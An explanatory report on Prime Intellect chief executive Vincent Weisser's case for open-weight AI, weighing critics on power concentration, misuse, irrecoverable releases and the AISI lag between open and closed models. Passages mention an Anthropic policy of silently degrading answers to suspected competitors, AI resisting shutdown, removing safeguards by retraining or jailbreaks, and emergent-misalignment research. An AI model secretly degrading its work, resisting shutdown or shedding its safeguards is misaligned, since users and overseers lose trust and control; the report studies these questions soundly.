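# Vincent Weisser on open-weight AI: its risks, its critics and its regulation

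## Weisser, Prime Intellect and the record of his statements

Vincent Weisser is co-founder and chief executive of Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that trains AI models, publishes them for anyone to download, and sells computing power and software to others who want to do the same. He argues publicly that advanced AI is safer when many people have it than when a few companies or governments control it, and he opposes most of the AI safety rules that legislators have proposed. His critics worry above all that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release.

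Weisser came to AI from cryptocurrency and from attempts to fund science outside the usual institutions. According to AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, a 2026 conference profile, he studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences, co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange dex.blue, and then worked on projects around VitaDAO, an online collective that pools its members' money for research on ageing. Mario Gabriele, who interviewed him for the podcast The Generalist in March 2026, says he also helped secure about $40 million for unconventional research and helped organise Zuzalu, a temporary community started by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The Foresight Institute's *Vincent Weisser* page includes recordings of a 2023 talk on why to decentralise science and a 2025 talk on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) can solve science.

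He founded Prime Intellect with Johannes Hagemann. In April 2024, Fortune reported their first funding round in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024). At the time, Prime Intellect described itself as a "decentralized AI platform and protocol" whose contributors of computing power, code, data, money or expertise would co-own the resulting models.

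### What an open release is

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and running the model combines them with what the user types. A model is closed if its developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets people use it only through an app or a programming interface, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their strongest models. If the developer posts the file for download instead, the model has open weights.

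Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires the developer to release the training code and information about the training data, so that outsiders can see how the developer arrived at the weights. In everyday debate people use the two terms interchangeably, and Weisser often says "open source" where "open weights" would be more precise. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, define open source as any process for sharing, building and distributing technology publicly and transparently, a definition broad enough to cover both.

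Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, treats openness as a spectrum, and Prime Intellect's own largest model, *INTELLECT-3*, is a fair example of why. The company published the weights, the training software, the datasets, and the practice tasks and tests it had used. The licences on its model card, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone alter the model and sell the result. But the training started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and the published recipe covers only what Prime Intellect did afterwards, so rebuilding INTELLECT-3 from scratch would also require Z.ai's recipe for the base model.

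A person who has the file can run it on hardware they control, without any developer seeing the questions or answers. Running a large model costs money but does not require a data centre. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025), a later version of the same model, runs on two Nvidia H200 chips. In early 2025 Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, quoted Prime Intellect's rental price for an H200 at $1.49 an hour. At that price, two would cost about three dollars an hour.

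Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* describes how Ramp, a financial software company, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to search spreadsheets. Prime Intellect says the model beat Anthropic's Opus at that one task and ran 27% faster than Haiku, Anthropic's small model. Researchers can also study open weights directly and trace what happens inside the model as it works, while users of a closed model see little beyond its output.

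A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to recall it. The owner of a closed model can correct a fault, close an abusive customer's account or withdraw the model altogether, and a government can order it to. Lambert and Xu mention that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Nobody could enforce such a ban on a model people had already downloaded. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 1,158 downloads of INTELLECT-3.1 in a single month and listed eight compressed versions of it. If Prime Intellect deleted its page, fewer newcomers would find the model and cautious firms might drop it, but every existing copy would still run, and anyone set on misusing the model would keep theirs. Many safety proposals, Slater notes, assume that a single company controls distribution and can govern what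 happens downstream, but no company has that control over open weights.

### The models and the business

Prime Intellect's early research dealt with a practical obstacle. Developers usually train a large model on thousands of chips that exchange results after every step, so the chips have to sit close together on very fast links. Prime Intellect adapted a Google DeepMind method, DiLoCo, that needs far less communication:

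1. Each site takes a copy of the model and trains it alone for hundreds of steps.
2. It then sends out only the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it ended with.
3. The system combines the differences from all sites into one update, and every site carries on from the updated model.

Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines in five countries on three continents, and released it on 29 November 2024. Three months later, the company wrote in *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) that the run had proved distributed training can match the efficiency of a single site. Labenz said, more carefully, that distributed training works up to at least 10 billion parameters. His wording is better because 10 billion was already small compared with the leading models of the day.

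INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters, followed on 11 May 2025. This time the company distributed a different stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. Much of the computing goes into producing attempts, which scattered machines can do without constant contact. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), a summary of an interview with Weisser, puts the cost at roughly $100,000. It also reports that checking the work of outside machines adds about 1% to the computing load.

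INTELLECT-3 came out on 26 November 2025. It has 106 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active at any one moment, and Prime Intellect claims the best results for a model of its size in mathematics, code, science and reasoning. Seven weeks earlier, WIRED's *This Startup Wants to Spark a US DeepSeek Moment* (2025) had described the model, then still in training, as a demonstration of distributed reinforcement learning on varied hardware in different locations. According to the company's release post, however, training took two months on one cluster of 512 H200 chips. INTELLECT-3 is therefore evidence that a small company can turn someone else's open base model into a competitive one, but not that a scattered network can train a model of that size.

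Prime Intellect's list of posts also includes METAGENE-1, a January 2025 model for pandemic detection. The entries from the first half of 2026 mix research, partnerships and product launches. The company rents out computing power, runs a training platform called Lab, and charges for inference (running models on a customer's behalf). Some of those models, such as GLM-5.3, come from other developers. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a coding job that used over 200 billion tokens (word fragments) from GLM-5.3 on Prime Intellect's own service. AI Council's *Vincent Weisser*, another conference profile, names Perplexity, Ramp and Arcee as customers.

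Investors have put over $150 million into Prime Intellect. The largest part, $130 million, came from the Series A round of July 2026, which was led by Radical Ventures and included the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell. Axios (2026) reported a valuation of $1 billion. Prime Intellect claimed in its own announcement that it had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue (the recent rate of sales projected over a full year).

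Weisser therefore has a large commercial stake in the question he argues about. Prime Intellect earns money when other firms train and run open models, and a law that stopped developers from publishing capable weights would cut off the supply of models those firms start from. INTELLECT-3 was also built from an open model. VitaDAO and the 2023 talk are evidence that he favoured decentralised institutions before the company had revenue, and he may well have built it because he held the view. His stake is still a good reason to check his factual claims against people who have no commercial interest in the question.

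### The record of his statements

Weisser has made most of his statements on these questions on podcasts and at conferences, and the written records vary widely in quality. The Cognitive Revolution interview has the fullest record, a complete transcript. The Index's podcast episode *Building & Training Open AI Intelligence* (May 2025) has show notes and chapter titles.

| Date | Source | Form | Whose words |
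|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | Machine-made transcript | Weisser's, Hagemann's and Labenz's |
| 6 May 2025 | The Index | Show notes | The podcast's |
| 13 May 2025 | TBPN Digest | Summary of an interview | The digest's |
| October 2025 | *This Startup Wants to Spark a US DeepSeek Moment* | News article | WIRED's |
| 1 December 2025 | TBPN Digest | Summary of an interview | The digest's |
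| 24 March 2026 | Gabriele | Show notes with one quotation | Gabriele's, apart from the quotation |
| 2026 | AI Engineer | Conference profile | The organisers' |

The Cognitive Revolution published its episode on 5 February 2025 and most likely recorded it between 20 and 30 January. One chapter covers training in the style of R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January. Labenz mentions in his introduction that a Google paper on an improved DiLoCo, dated 30 January, appeared just after the recording. Weisser's comments on laws and rival labs in the episode therefore predate INTELLECT-2, and they predate by well over a year the US executive order on reviewing AI models that Lambert and Xu discuss, so they do not show his opinion of anything later.

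The interview runs for two and a quarter hours, but only about fifteen minutes cover regulation, the labs' safety plans and the choice between open and closed models. Software made the transcript, which is especially unreliable on names. When Weisser lists the lab leaders whose forecasts he finds plausible, the text reads "from them as DiLoCo, Sam". He presumably named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, but that is a guess. Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration, which its supporters shorten to d/acc, appears as "DEAC". The meaning is clear in most places, but exact quotations should come from passages without apparent errors or from the audio.

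The speaker labels need the same care. At one point the software labels a single word from the middle of a question by Labenz as Hagemann's. More important, some of the bluntest lines really are Hagemann's. He calls a world with only one superintelligence the most dangerous outcome (the transcript has "superintendent"). Just before that, Weisser says he fears a powerful intelligence that only big states, big technology companies and a few individuals can use. The two men say they agree, but these are different worries, and a critic could accept one and reject the other.

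Gabriele is the best source for Weisser's own words on the first worry, and quotes him as saying, "One superintelligence is much less safe than infinite superintelligence." Gabriele's title for the episode has "a thousand" instead of "infinite", a more modest claim that is easier to defend. The notes also contrast misaligned AI with AI that perfectly serves a small group of institutions, but this phrasing is Gabriele's too. It may be a faithful summary of what Weisser said over more than an hour, but the notes do not include his reasoning.

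The notes to The Index are even looser. They put "too cheap to meter" in quotation marks, and that attribution is safe because Weisser uses the phrase in the Cognitive Revolution interview. The line about a race to decide who will own AGI opens with "As Vincent puts it" but has no quotation marks. The two TBPN digests are more condensed. The December 2025 digest reports a thesis that software companies will train their own specialised models instead of relying on closed ones, and attributes it to Prime Intellect as a company. Such summaries are good evidence of what Weisser talked about, but only weakly show how strongly he put it.

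The same goes for the 2026 profile by AI Engineer, which attributes to him the argument that access to weights means little if a few companies control the infrastructure for improving them. If he put it that way, he conceded that publishing weights does not by itself spread power very far, and he also described the gap that his company's products fill.

The rest of the record consists of the company's own texts. The post that introduced INTELLECT-3 ends with a complaint about "obscure models hidden behind the APIs" of companies that want to own everything. The post is unsigned, although AI Engineer lists Weisser as a co-author of the model's technical report. The funding announcement of July 2026 closes in the name of the whole team and quotes a customer, Ramp's co-chief executive. As chief executive, Weisser is responsible for both texts, and he presumably agrees with them. But they are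 sales material, and are better evidence of the company's position than of his.

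## Why he thinks open release is safer than closed control

Weisser thinks open models are safer for two reasons. First, he fears a world in which a few governments and companies have far better AI than everyone else. Second, he thinks outsiders will find and fix faults in open models that they would never notice in closed ones. A reader can accept either reason without the other, and they justify different amounts of openness.

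### A few holders or many

The argument about power has four steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at most intellectual work, is plausible within about ten years.
2. If only a few states or companies have it, they can shut everyone else out of power, even if the AI does exactly what they ask.
3. Publishing the weights of the strongest models gives many people the same AI.
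4. Many holders of similar strength keep one another in check.

The numbering is reconstructed from remarks Weisser made at different points in the Cognitive Revolution interview. He said in early 2025 that superintelligence would probably arrive within the next decade. He expected quick progress in coding and mathematics and slower progress in fields that are hard to simulate, such as medicine. He also thought reliability would delay its use, since nobody wants an investment agent that loses all their money 1% of the time.

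His forecast looks less bold now. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, asked the US government in July 2026 to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The worry about power does not depend on the date. Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), compares AI with railroads, oil and electricity, which were not intelligent but still changed who could take part in the economy and who grew powerful.

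The second step concerns alignment. Researchers call an AI aligned when it does what the people in charge of it intend, and Weisser asks who those people will be. Governments and companies have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, resign, strike or talk to the press. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about misaligned AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that when AI does the work, "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." He reckoned that if there are one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its best few models, about ten minds will decide almost everything.

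Kokotajlo added that nobody can yet choose the values of those minds, because nobody has solved alignment. If somebody did, the owners would choose the values. A workforce or an army that never disobeys is more dangerous under a bad owner than one that sometimes does, so better alignment could make this problem worse.

Weisser told Labenz that the biggest risk was a few owners "completely disenfranchising large parts of humanity". As evidence he mentioned worrying stories about power-seeking at almost all the major labs, but he gave no details. Konwinski cites a more specific case, a 2026 Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a product's answers when users seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. The US government exercised similar control in June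 2026, when it issued an order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models. Neither case comes close to disenfranchising anyone, but companies and governments evidently do use their control over access.

### What a download gives its owner

Open models are now strong enough for the third step to matter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came close to the best US models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But running it takes a lot of hardware. Although only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active in any one request, all of them have to be in memory, as Dugan (2026) points out in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*. At one byte per parameter, they would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips. The hosting company Northflank says Moonshot recommends 64 or more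 chips for production use.

At the price Labenz quoted in early 2025, 64 H200s would cost about $95 an hour, or over $800,000 for a year of continuous use. A university or a mid-sized company could pay that, but a household would have to buy answers from a firm that runs the model. It would still be better off than with a single supplier, because several firms can offer the same model and its developer cannot withdraw it.

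Computing power also determines how much someone can do with the same model. A lab with 100,000 chips can run over a thousand times as many copies as a university with 64. Weisser said in the interview that there is a "gigantic long tail" of smaller data centres, as well as graphics cards in people's homes. Hagemann was more cautious. He said home cards could help to produce training data, but distributed training needed high-end chips such as the H100.

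Weisser seems to agree that weights alone are not enough. AI Engineer's profile credits him with that argument, and he made a similar point on a panel in mid-2026. He said Prime Intellect's goal from the beginning was to open "not just the models, but also the full stack" for training them (AI Engineer, *Local Models*, 2026).

The company's own answer is reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect wrote in its July 2026 funding announcement that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, had concentrated frontier AI in a handful of labs, and that reinforcement learning "breaks that open". The claim is partly right. Ramp's spreadsheet model is good evidence that a customer can improve a model for its own use without a frontier lab's help. But reinforcement learning has to start from a model that somebody has already pre-trained, and Konwinski puts the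 full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Smaller companies can do some pre-training. Lucas Atkins, the chief technology officer of Arcee AI, said on the panel that his company had set out to pre-train a 400-billion-parameter model in six months and had "figured it out", with help from Nvidia and Prime Intellect.

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that if models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good and economically valuable, loose federations of organisations might pool their computers to train powerful models. Prime Intellect then trained its next, larger model on a single cluster, so its own record does not yet support this idea.

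For now, people who download weights depend on a few developers who can afford to pre-train and choose to publish. Any of them can keep its next model private. Weisser expects the supply of open models to continue, and on the panel he thought it "pretty likely" that within twelve months they would be better than Anthropic's Fable was at the time. Even if he is right, the public would be up to a year behind the labs. That lag would hardly matter in a slow-moving field, but it could be decisive if AI starts to speed up AI research, as the employees who signed the July letter fear.

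### One superintelligence or a thousand

Weisser concludes that one superintelligence is more dangerous than a thousand. Gabriele used this modest form of the conclusion as a title. If there is only one, nothing can resist a mistake by the system or a bad order from its owner, but among a thousand of similar strength, the other 999 can notice and push back. Weisser adds that people cannot defend themselves against an advanced AI unless they have one too.

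This works only if the thousand are roughly equal, which is doubtful given the differences in computing power. They also have to differ from one another. If a thousand organisations download the same model, a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Weisser's case is stronger for models that different developers have trained separately, but there are far fewer of those than there are downloads.

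Labenz asked Weisser whether such a world could be stable, and said he struggled to imagine it himself. He had asked several questions in a row, starting with whether people would still have jobs, and Weisser mostly talked about jobs. Billionaires keep working although they could stop, he said, so other people will probably also keep busy once they no longer need the money. He expects them to raise children, make art and start companies, and to keep paying for human company in restaurants, theatres and childcare. Office workers, he said, will each direct many AIs. Even if he is right about how people would spend their time, his answer does not explain why no holder of a powerful AI would overpower the others.

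When Labenz asked about things getting out of control, Weisser said that the industrial revolution had brought chaos, perhaps even civil war, but that its benefits had still been far greater than its harms. He thought a world government set up to prevent a catastrophe would probably be the bigger risk. He seems to accept that the transition could be rough. His example is awkward, though, because the countries that industrialised first used their lead to conquer much of the rest of the world. In the introduction he recorded afterwards, Labenz was still unsure that a balance would hold, but he added that nobody else had a credible overall plan either.

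### Sharing the worry but not the remedy

Some people fear concentrated power as much as Weisser does and still reject open release as a general rule. The computer scientists Parth Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), describe a dilemma. An open model as good as the best closed ones would spread power, but nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on it after release, and a government that already restricts closed models is unlikely to allow its release. A weaker open model would avoid the safety problem but leave the power with the labs.

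They propose new public-interest institutions, permanently backed by government, industry and philanthropists, where independent researchers could study frontier models from the inside under rules the labs do not control. They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent: governments kept the designs secret, but independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and challenge official policy. Konwinski, who rejects "openness at all costs", wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing, but admits its budget would not match those of the largest labs.

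On Weisser's premises, neither plan goes far enough. A public institute can warn people that a company is abusing its AI, but it gives them no AI of their own, and it would depend partly on governments, which he also fears. Asawa and Gonzalez note that the frontier labs started out with similar aims and changed when they needed more money. But to answer their dilemma, Weisser has to show that developers can publish very capable models without enabling a disaster, and arguments about power cannot show this. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* calls balance of power "the foundation of safety", but the company does not treat the safety of such releases as settled. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases.

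### The argument about inspection

Later in the same interview, Weisser also argued that "we would be in a way safer situation" if all frontier models were completely open source, because outsiders could find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and others could work out defences. He compared this with the internet and blockchains, whose code is public and which he considers safer because so many people have tried to break them. He said he would want people to be able to see an AI system's code, verify it and test it before he handed it his healthcare or the education of children.

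Prime Intellect later signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which draws the same comparison with open-source software. Willison counts 235 companies among its signatories. The signatories also concede that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse.

The comparison with software is weaker than it sounds, because source code is a list of instructions that a programmer can read, and nobody has written down a model's behaviour in that way. If a banking program fails to ask for a password before it displays an account, a programmer can find where the check should be, add it and confirm that the hole is gone. The program that runs a model mostly describes multiplications, and the model's answers depend on its billions of weights, none of which stands for a rule such as "refuse to help with poisons". People have to run the model to find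 out how it behaves, and they can try a million questions and still miss the one that exposes a fault. Reading the training code and data would show them what the model learned from, but it would not let them predict everything the model will do.

Repairs also work differently. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the public code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about a third of its money. Ethereum's developers recovered it by persuading most of the network to switch to a changed version of Ethereum's software. The developer of an open model can also publish a corrected version, and a hospital that had been getting bad medical advice from the old one would install it. But somebody who was using the fault to get help with a crime would keep the old copy. Weisser's analogy therefore holds for faults that hurt a model's users, but not for faults that some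 users want.

Labenz objected that models with public weights are "not that much less of a black box". He had invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of Meta's open Llama models, and he said researchers were still far from being able to declare such a model fully under control. He then asked about METAGENE-1, so Weisser never replied to the objection.

As Atkins said on the 2026 panel, the operator of an open model can know for certain which model is running, while the user of a remote service has to trust the provider. AI Engineer's article on the panel sensibly limits this claim to the model's identity, since the model's answers still need checking. Chris Alexiuk of Nvidia went further and said that people can mostly work out from the weights what data went into a model, but the article notes that the panel offered no method for doing so completely.

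Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers that pass between its layers as it answers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. They can also train a copy to have a particular fault and compare it with the original. The ATOM Project, an appeal for open models that Weisser signed, calls open weights and data "the core currency of recent AI research".

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used both techniques on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on bad medical advice, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They found a consistent difference between its internal activity during harmful and harmless answers. When they removed that pattern from other copies of the model, including some trained on different bad data, the harmful behaviour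 fell sharply. This is the kind of finding and fixing that Weisser has in mind, and it did not require Alibaba's involvement. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had introduced the fault themselves. Someone inspecting Kimi K3, which is 200 times larger, would not know this, or when to stop looking.

Experiments like these require access to the weights, but the weights don't have to be public. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest that a lab could give outside researchers secure access, and Weisser himself said that closed labs should open their systems to people who would examine them closely. But if this is left to the labs, Asawa and Gonzalez argue, a lab can pick the researchers, limit what they study and end the arrangement when it likes. A lab that publishes the weights gives up that control, and people it would never have thought to invite can study them too.

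## His answers on misuse and loss of control

Open release makes two other dangers harder to contain. People can misuse a powerful model, for example to break into computers or develop a biological weapon. An AI system can also act against human intentions until nobody can correct or stop it. Researchers call this loss of control. Weisser treats misuse as a practical problem with practical remedies, and he regards most talk of loss of control as speculation.

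### Loss of control

Weisser told Labenz that people would have a "gigantic workforce" of AIs and would "hopefully" stay on top of it. Labenz responded to the word "hopefully" by asking whether Weisser had a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Weisser called p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, not very useful and even dangerous. He had met too many people who gave a figure such as 20% and, when he asked why, could only say that somebody else had the same one. He said it is so hard to know when and how a catastrophe might happen that the question is almost not worth pondering. He blamed utilitarian philosophy for making people confident about futures they cannot know, and for policies built on that confidence. Someone with even a low p(doom), he said, may call for heavy regulation in Europe,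 and the industry then moves elsewhere.

He is right that if ten people repeat one person's guess about a probability, there is still only one guess. But he went on to say that over shorter periods the probabilities are "stacked in favor of good outcomes". That is also an estimate, which he couldn't justify if the probability is unknowable, and he supported it no better than the people he criticised.

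Labenz pressed Weisser on this. Labenz puts his own p(doom) at 5 to 95%, or sometimes 10 to 90%, by which he means that nobody has given him a good enough reason either to stop worrying or to give up. He agreed that the number was of little use and asked whether Weisser shared the worry behind it. Weisser repeated his comparison to the industrial revolution and added the internet as another technology whose benefits outweighed the disruption. Both examples are about disruption, but Labenz had asked about things getting out of control. People who fear loss of control think that a sufficiently capable AI might resist being shut down, which a factory does not do.

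Weisser expects superintelligence within about ten years, so he cannot reply that AI will never become that capable. Gabriele lists Nick Bostrom among his intellectual influences, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is best known for arguing that people could lose control of such a system. Weisser said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that predictions of this kind had held up surprisingly well. He seems to accept Bostrom's forecast but to be much less afraid of losing control.

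He worries more that people will lose their autonomy by "putting life on autopilot with AGI", or lose their freedom by handing too much power to the state. The first worry is close to a slow loss of control, in which people give up one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Open release does little to prevent this, because people can let a model on their own computer run their lives as easily as one on OpenAI's servers, although they would be free to change the local model.

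Weisser said there should be more funding for superalignment, research on keeping AI under control when it is smarter than the people supervising it. He also described a gradual approach in which developers build a system in small steps, test and improve it, and then make it accessible to everyone. This approach suits a closed service, whose owner can return to an earlier version when something goes wrong, but a faulty version stays in circulation once its weights are public.

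Keeping a model's weights secret evidently does not guarantee that its developer has it under control. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, names "the OpenAI model hack of Hugging Face" as one of two events that made the debate about open models more urgent. Secret weights do let the developer stop running the model and change it. If OpenAI had already published the weights, other people could have kept running the same model.

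### Misuse and the responsibility of users

Weisser argued that responsibility for misuse lies partly with the user. People can misuse cars and the internet, he said, but most use them lawfully, and he expects the same of advanced AI. He therefore thinks effort should go into stopping the "very tiny minority" who do harm. He also called the labs' current safety work reasonable, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

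Most users are probably lawful, but a small minority can do a great deal of damage. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders favour open models for making sexual images of children. The models run offline on the offenders' own machines, where others have little chance to moderate or detect what they produce. In biology, a single person might do great damage, because a new pathogen could spread far beyond where it was released.

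The comparison with cars also leaves out how societies hold drivers responsible, through number plates, licences and police stops. The UK government's AI Security Institute study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that monitoring use, filtering requests and banning abusive users all require control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

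Governments would have to stop the minority by other means. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity for infrastructure such as power grids. Weisser could support both, since they target harmful acts without restricting models. But screening only works if an abuser needs something from a supplier who can refuse, and somebody who makes abusive images at home needs no such supplier.

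His other argument is that ordinary people cannot defend themselves against an advanced AI unless they have one too. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a hospital can use a model to look for flaws in its own software and repair them before an attacker finds them. A closed model would also work as long as the provider keeps serving the hospital, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic's foreign users showed that access can end suddenly.

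The argument is much weaker for biological attacks. An AI on a laptop does not protect its owner from a virus. It might help researchers design a vaccine, but somebody still has to test, manufacture and distribute it.

### Defensive acceleration and METAGENE-1

Weisser's answer to this is Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration (d/acc). He described its aim as speeding up defensive technologies, democracy and decentralisation. Its supporters want tools such as vaccines and disease surveillance to advance faster than the means of attack, and they don't want a central authority to control those tools. Weisser told Labenz that with vaccines and early detection, even another COVID would not be a problem. He also blamed COVID on mistakes in American and Chinese research. That explanation is disputed, but early warning would be useful whatever the cause.

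Prime Intellect's contribution is METAGENE-1, a model it built with the University of Southern California and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing the model, lists Hagemann as an author but not Weisser.

The project and its partners collected wastewater for six months, including in cities in California and Missouri. Sequencing machines read more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from the genetic material in it, mostly in fragments of 100 to 300. About 55% of the fragments matched bacteria, 2% matched viruses, and 41% matched nothing in the reference database. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next piece of a sequence, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word.

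Weisser stressed how little computing this took. The transcript gives his figure as "$2,030,000", but he most likely said "twenty, thirty thousand dollars". The paper reports about 370 billion tokens and 32 H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. That works out to roughly 11,000 chip-hours, or about $22,000 at two dollars per chip-hour.

The model can act as an alarm because it predicts unfamiliar sequences less accurately than familiar ones. In a first test, Liu and colleagues gave it 5,000 fragments each of wastewater sequences, human DNA, mouse DNA and random letters, and counted any fragment with a prediction error above 3 as an anomaly. The average error was 1.24 for wastewater and between 5.2 and 5.8 for the others. The model scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on a measure that accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The test was easy because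 the wastewater fragments came from the model's own training data, and because a new virus would probably look much less out of place in sewage than random letters do.

In another test, the researchers trained the model further on small sets of labelled fragments and measured how well it picked out those from viruses that infect humans. It averaged 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and the best rival scored 88. But the labels came from databases of known viruses, so a high score does not mean that the model would detect an uncatalogued one. METAGENE-1 is a promising research tool, but neither test comes close to showing that it would detect a new pandemic early.

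The safety case for METAGENE-1 is stronger. The model handles at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 2,300 letters at the average token length in its training data, while the genome of the virus that causes COVID has about 30,000 letters. Users also cannot give the model instructions in ordinary language. Labenz called it "architecturally incapable" of generating new pathogens. Liu and colleagues are more careful. They write that the short context limits the model's use for designing sequences, and they judge the risk of releasing it to be minimal.

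A general frontier model has none of these limits. It can read long documents, follow complicated instructions and reason about biology, which is why people pay for it. Liu and colleagues contrast METAGENE-1 with large language models on this point and call for rigorous safety assessments before anyone decides whether to release larger genomic models. Hagemann has therefore co-authored an argument for conditional release, whereas Weisser said in the interview that the world would be safer if all frontier models were completely open source.

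Labenz asked which other projects were so clearly defensive, and doubted that a general-purpose AI scientist would be one. Weisser suggested a model of a virtual cell and a simple autonomous scientist that people could supervise. He had earlier praised AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as having very little risk of misuse. The virtual cell might be similarly low-risk, depending on what it could do. An AI scientist good enough to develop vaccines would have a lot of knowledge that could also help an attacker, so its makers would need more than d/acc to decide whether to publish the weights.

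### Releases that nobody can recall

Before the conversation turned to METAGENE-1, Labenz raised the hardest problem for Weisser's position. A developer might test a model, find it harmless and publish the weights. Months later, somebody could discover a better way to train such models and apply it to the published copy. The model could then do things the developer never tested for, and the developer could not take it back.

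Labenz gave the example of DeepSeek, which had just shown that further training could make other developers' mid-sized open models far better at reasoning, probably more than those developers would have expected. Prime Intellect later did something similar with INTELLECT-3. Open models let Ramp train a better spreadsheet assistant, and a criminal could use the same freedom to train a better hacking assistant.

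Developers can try to anticipate this. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. That is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI could only use the training methods it knew about at the time. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI judged the results by its own standards, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

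Weisser never answered the objection directly, though Labenz did not wait for an answer. Labenz brought up METAGENE-1 as an example of how to get the benefits of openness without the danger, and asked Weisser to describe it. Weisser did so, but he did not say what should happen if a general model turns out to be dangerous after its release.

He could reply that defenders get the improved model too. This helps where they can act quickly, but many organisations take months to install security updates, and an attacker needs to find only one that has not yet done so. Hedlin (2026) offers another reply in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He accepts that there is no "kill switch" but argues that Chinese developers would supply the world with open models even if American ones stopped. He wants American researchers to find ways to remove dangerous abilities before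 release, so that users cannot easily restore them. Özcan and colleagues support similar research, but note that critics say existing methods either weaken useful abilities or fail to withstand tampering. Progress on this research would help Weisser's case more than another METAGENE-1 would, because it would apply to general models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, says users can still bypass built-in safeguards by retraining a model or tricking it with prompts.

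### How much warning closed models give

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, defenders get some warning before open models have it too. In July 2026, AISI tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, the best open model it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

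A company that saw in February 2026 what Opus 4.6 could do on the short tasks had until June to prepare for an open model with similar skills. The next deadline was more worrying because in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. If the lag stayed the same, an open model would match them between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat those jumps.

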